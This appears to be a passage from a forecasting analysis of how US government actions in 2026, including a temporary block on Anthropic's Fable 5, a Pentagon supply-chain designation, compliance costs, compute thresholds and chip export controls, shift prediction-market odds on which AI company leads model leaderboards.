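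On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

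The new classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That could lower Fable 5's measured performance, since a test may score the older model's answer. A government can therefore affect a ranking even after it lets a model return.

### Bets on the model's return

Traders were soon betting on when Fable 5 would come back. Briefs' *Traders Bet Anthropic Gets Its AI Model Back By July* (2026) and Kalshi give these prices:

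| Fable 5 available again | Exchange | 16 June | About 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | Kalshi | 58% | 57% |
| By 1 July, for US customers | Polymarket | 67% | – |
| Before 10 July | Kalshi | 74% | 67% |
| Before 17 July | Kalshi | – | 75% |

The first two rows differ slightly in wording, and the model's return on 1 July literally met "by 1 July" but missed "before 1 July" by one day. Some of the nine-point difference between the exchanges on 16 June may have come from this wording.

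Subtracting the Kalshi prices from one another gives the chance for each period. In mid-June, traders gave only a 10% chance to a return between 1 and 9 July, and 25% to a return after 16 July or none at all. They were right to expect a short suspension, although the outcome they thought most likely, a return in June, didn't happen.

### How June's leadership contract moved

Anthropic's price in Polymarket's contract for June rose during the suspension. In the table below, the early-June prices come from Accrue, those for 15 June from CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and those for 17 June from a later copy of the same page. The other two rows come from Blockchain News reports, *Trump officials meet Anthropic as Polymarket puts it at 91%* and *Trump eases Anthropic security fears as Polymarket odds slip to 94.7%*. The last column shows how Anthropic's price would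 have changed if only time had passed.

| Date | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, from passing time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June, before the launch | 79.7% | 14.5% | – | 80% |
| 15 June | 89.9% | 6.5% | 2.8% | 87% |
| About 16 June | 91.35% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 88% |
| 17 June | 92.1% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 89% |
| About 20 June | 94.7% | 3.65% | 2.0% | 91% |

A leader's price tends to rise as the deadline approaches, because rivals have less time to overtake it. If the first price dates from about 5 June, 25 days before the deadline, it implies an overtaking rate of 0.27 per month:

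0.797 = e^(−h × 25/30), which gives h ≈ 0.27

At that rate, Anthropic's chance would have risen to 87% by 15 June without any news. The actual price was about three points higher. The launch of Fable 5 might explain the difference, but no price is known from between the launch and the order, so the effects of the two events can't be separated.

They do rule out a large and lasting loss. Small moves in the following week also had little to do with the dispute. Anthropic's price rose from 90.75% to 91.35% around its first meetings with officials. It later slipped from 96.2% to 94.7% after President Trump said he no longer considered the company a security threat, even though that should have been good news.

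Longer contracts show no obvious damage either. Kalshi's year-end market had Claude at 59% in mid-May, 62.4% during the suspension and 66.2% in mid-August.

### Why an older Claude model won the month

Anthropic won the June contract without needing Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had won every monthly contract since February, the order didn't cover it, and no rival passed it before 30 June. Polymarket's contract pays according to which company leads, so any eligible Claude model could win it for Anthropic. Kalshi's contract on the "thinking" version of Opus 4.6 also paid out.

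It isn't clear whether Fable 5 ever had a score on the text board in June. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded it on three other Arena boards two days after its launch: first for code by 98 points, second for images and fifth for documents. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), an automated summary, put it first on Arena on 16 June with 1,510 points, four ahead of GPT-5.5. That ranking is hard to reconcile with Kalshi's result two weeks later, unless the summary used a different version of the scores or Arena removed Fable 5 in the meantime.

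Arena's current rules would have given it a reason to exclude Fable 5, because they require paid API access to a new model to stay open for 30 days and Anthropic shut Fable 5 off after three. An order barring foreigners from using a model could also make it ineligible, even if every American could still use it, because Arena requires worldwide availability.

Unlike Arena, the Epoch Capabilities Index ranks results that already exist. Fable 5 took first place there in June and held it through July, including the days when nobody outside Anthropic could use the model. A block can therefore make a company lose first place on Arena without affecting its place on an index.

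### When a block would cost a company the lead

If a company would otherwise finish first with the blocked model, then

fall in its chance of winning = P(block in force at the check) × P(none of its other models is first)

In June, Anthropic's first factor turned out to be 1, and its second was close to zero. For a contract on one named model, the second factor is always 1, because the company's other models don't count.

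In late November, Google would have kept first place even if a government had blocked its top model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Google's Argon would have led with 1,520 points, eight ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder. An order against the whole Gemini 4 family would probably have put Meta first. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an order is likely to cover one model or every model above some level of capability.

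Orrery's *The market moved* gives a rough figure for the first factor. In early July, Polymarket traders saw a 31% chance that the government would remove another Anthropic model from public access before the end of the year. Spread evenly over six months, this comes to

−ln(1 − 0.31) / 6 ≈ 0.062 removals per month

If each removal lasted 19 days, Anthropic would have had a blocked model on about 4% of days (0.062 × 19/30.4). So even if it depended on one model for first place, the risk of another such order would have lowered its chance in a month-end contract by about four percentage points. A six-month block would lower it far more. The 31% is a weak estimate because only about $10,400 had been traded in this market, and no second removal is known.

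The order could also have slowed Anthropic's research, because its foreign employees couldn't use the new model. If Fable 5 made research 20% faster and nobody at the company could use it for 19 days, the delay would be about three days by the earlier formula for waiting periods, or roughly 0.1 points on Epoch's index.

### Government checks before release

OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same month. According to Lance!, the US government asked it for security reasons to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of partners. OpenAI later made the model more widely available.

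A staged release can keep a model from counting towards a contract, because Arena ranks only public models. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the text board on 31 July, the day July's contracts settled, and Anthropic won that month too. The delay probably changed very little, since in mid-June traders gave OpenAI only a 2 to 3% chance of winning that month. It would have mattered much more for a company whose next model was likely to take the lead.

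Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June about government access to advanced models before release. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, says it requires federal vetting for up to a month. Kalshi says it asks companies to share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners get them. Anthropic later promised to help develop a "voluntary" standard, which fits Kalshi's description better.

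Suppose every developer did have to wait 30 days with each new frontier model. No new rival could appear in the first month, so today's leader would be safe from new releases for that long. After that, models would arrive at the usual rate, only a month late. At August's overtaking rate of 0.095, the leader's chance of holding first place would change like this:

| Contract ends after | No waiting period | Every new model waits 30 days |
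|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 100% |
| 3 months | 75% | 83% |
| 12 months | 32% | 35% |

The 100% figure does not account for models already released but not yet scored, or for ordinary movements in the votes. The benefit to the leader is largest for short contracts and nearly disappears for year-long ones.

A rule that covered only models beyond the current frontier would help followers instead. The leader would have to delay its next model, while a follower could still release one that matched the frontier. Each 30-day wait would let followers make up about 1.25 points on Epoch's index.

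Anthropic warned that a government recall of every model with a flaw like Fable 5's would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The leaderboard would then barely change, and the odds would strongly favour whichever company led when the halt began, if the government left that company's model online.

### The Pentagon's designation

On 27 February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The action restricted customers rather than a model. Anthropic's expected value at its stock market listing fell by about $75 billion and recovered within a day or two.

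*Mantic Monday* offers several reasons for the recovery. The Pentagon said it would keep using Claude for six months, which made the alleged danger less convincing, and it signed a similar contract with OpenAI. Government contracts made up about 5% of Anthropic's business, and work for military contractors made up perhaps another 5%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each owned about a tenth of Anthropic, so they had good reason to lobby for a narrow reading of the label.

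The courts have since split. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Such requests rarely succeed, but the firm thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

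For now, military contractors may have to find out where they use Claude and stop using it for Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In March, traders had given the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court. One of the two designations did survive, but it had no visible effect on who led, since Arena's voters don't care whether a defence contractor may use a model. Two days after the ruling, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 76% chance of finishing the year first. Google overtook it in October with the Gemini 4 models, and there is no sign that the ruling contributed.

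The original threat, which could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres, was far more serious. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 should give such an order a small probability. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the court's broad reading could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions on their technology conflict with what the government wants. A developer that kept such restrictions would therefore run a higher risk of losing customers than one that dropped them.

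### What compliance costs

Rules also affect the odds by costing some developers more than others. Some costs are fixed, such as writing a safety policy or setting up a system for reporting incidents. Others grow with the business, such as monitoring every request. As a share of revenue,

compliance cost = F / R + v

where F is the fixed cost per year, R is annual revenue, and v is the cost that comes with each dollar of sales. A large company has a smaller F/R, but v is the same for everyone.

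The best-known estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act comes from Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission. They estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. These figures cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models like Claude or Gemini. A frontier developer's costs are probably much higher.

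There are no known published estimates of what the main state laws cost a developer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. California's strictest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The table compares a company at that threshold with one a hundred times larger, using a hypothetical safety team of 50 specialists who cost $400,000 each.

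| Cost | Company with $500 million | Company with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU quality-management system, first year, about $0.5 million | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| One maximum fine in California, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Safety team, $20 million | 4% | 0.04% |
| Monitoring that costs 2% of revenue | 2% | 2% |

A 4% cost could hurt the smaller company, but it would hardly change who leads the frontier, because any company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford a $20 million safety team. Anthropic and OpenAI both have annualised revenue well above $50 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and the team would cost about 0.2% of that.

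Regulatory burdens that grow with computing use are more likely to matter among the leading developers. If a law required one company but not its rival to run monitoring like OpenAI's, which has a 20% overhead in computing power, that company would have less computing power left for research. If the law applied to both, neither would gain on the other.

Delay is a separate burden of regulation, and it can be the largest. A month's wait sets any frontier developer back about 1.25 points on Epoch's index, more than half of the two-point lead OpenAI held in September. A small company may also run out of money while it waits, but a large one can fund itself with sales of its older models.

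The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this figure doesn't measure what developers pay to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate uses the group's own assumptions.

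### Evidence from privacy law

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives some evidence that regulation can help large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

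The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

Something similar could happen with AI. A bank that is responsible for the AI it uses may feel safer buying from Google than from a start-up, regardless of what each company pays to comply with regulation. That would give large developers more revenue to spend on their next models.

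But the GDPR covers companies of nearly every size, while most frontier AI laws exempt small developers. The study also measured which suppliers websites chose, not which had the best technology. And the AI frontier is already so concentrated that few small competitors are left to drive out of the market. The GDPR evidence is therefore more useful for predicting market shares several years from now than first place on a leaderboard.

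### Who falls above a threshold

Lawmakers often use training computation to decide which developers a law covers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26. Epoch AI's rough estimates show how three models from 2025 and 2026 compare:

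| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | No, narrowly | No |

The thresholds are a poor guide to these models' capability. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index but falls below the American threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5's score and falls below both thresholds. OpenAI would still come under the FRONTIER Act if it trained any other model above 10^26.

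A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay below. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in about 11 months (12 × ln 5 / ln 6). An efficient follower could then match today's model without being covered by the law.

Thresholds therefore reduce the advantage that fixed costs give large companies, because the leaders pay those costs and developers well below the threshold don't. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold, with a frontier-sized training run but little revenue. Such a company might train a slightly smaller model to stay below the threshold. That would help the leaders by making a surprise challenger a little less likely, but they rarely lose first place to companies of that size.

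### Whether leaders want rules to hold back rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it by spreading fear. UA.News reports that critics found new support in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress. One of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

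Anthropic could benefit from rules that match what it already does. Before releasing Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A law requiring safeguards of that quality would require little extra work from Anthropic, while a new competitor would have to build them from scratch.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics, arguing that real regulatory capture happens over years and mostly in private. The debate over AI rules is taking place openly, and much of the public distrusts the industry, so companies have less chance of quietly writing their own rules. Still, the leaked bill shows that they do try to influence the text.

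Anthropic's proposals would also place a heavy burden on Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. A company with the most capable model would be among the first to face such a block, and Anthropic already faced one in June without any such law.

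Not all large technology companies want more rules. The trade group CCIA opposed Connecticut's AI law and wants a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Concern for small companies can therefore be used to argue against state regulation, as well as to question the motives of leading developers who ask for regulation.

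A rule shifts the odds towards Anthropic if it burdens Google and OpenAI more than it burdens Anthropic, whatever Anthropic's motives are. Testing requirements for all frontier models would probably burden the three about equally. They would mainly protect all three from smaller companies, which already have very little chance of taking first place.

### Chips and national borders

American rules restrain American developers more than Chinese ones. The US government could force Fable 5 offline because Anthropic is an American company, but it has no comparable power over Moonshot. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. A strict American testing law would therefore slow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not most Chinese developers.

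Chip export controls instead favor American developers, because they limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. By the estimates in the section on slowdowns, each doubling of the advantage in computing power adds about 1.6 months to the American lead, or two points on Epoch's index, once Chinese developers have learned what they can from American models.

In the table, a Chinese developer starts five points behind, as Moonshot was in July. The assumptions about measurement error and the quality of new releases are the same as in the section on capability ceilings.

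| American advantage in computing power | Gap | Chance that a Chinese release takes first place |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (looser controls) | 3 points | 14% |
| 16 times (today) | 5 points | 4% |
| 32 times (tighter controls) | 7 points | Under 1% |

On these assumptions, loosening the controls would change the odds more than tightening them, because a Chinese release already has little chance of taking first place. The table shows the odds after Chinese developers have had time to train models with the new supply of chips. Existing chips keep working, so a change in the rules today would probably take a year or more to have its full effect. The calculation leaves out the possibility that tighter controls would push Chinese companies to make better chips of their own.

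Controls on models could matter more than controls on chips if they stopped Chinese developers from learning from American systems. IFP estimates that the American lead would then roughly double. The June order barred all foreigners, including Chinese developers, but lasted only 19 days. American companies would lose their foreign customers under a lasting ban, and they would first need a reliable way to check nationality.

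If a company kept a new model out of the EU to avoid the AI Act, Arena might decide that the model wasn't available worldwide and leave it off its leaderboard. No such case is known among the current leaders.

Congress may tighten the chip controls soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a push from both parties to add stricter controls to the year-end defence bill. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also says Congress may act before the new members take their seats in January.

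### Where federal legislation stands

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their earlier draft in June. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

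On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws in force. She hasn't published the full text. Under that version, developers would have to meet the federal minimum plus whatever stricter states require, so a national law might not reduce their costs much.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it has used an executive order, a proposed national framework and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and it cut some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

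Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

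A new federal testing law is very unlikely to affect a contract that settles on 31 December. New York's RAISE Act takes effect one day later, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Another export-control directive is the more serious risk for December's contracts, because the one against Fable 5 took effect the day Anthropic received it.
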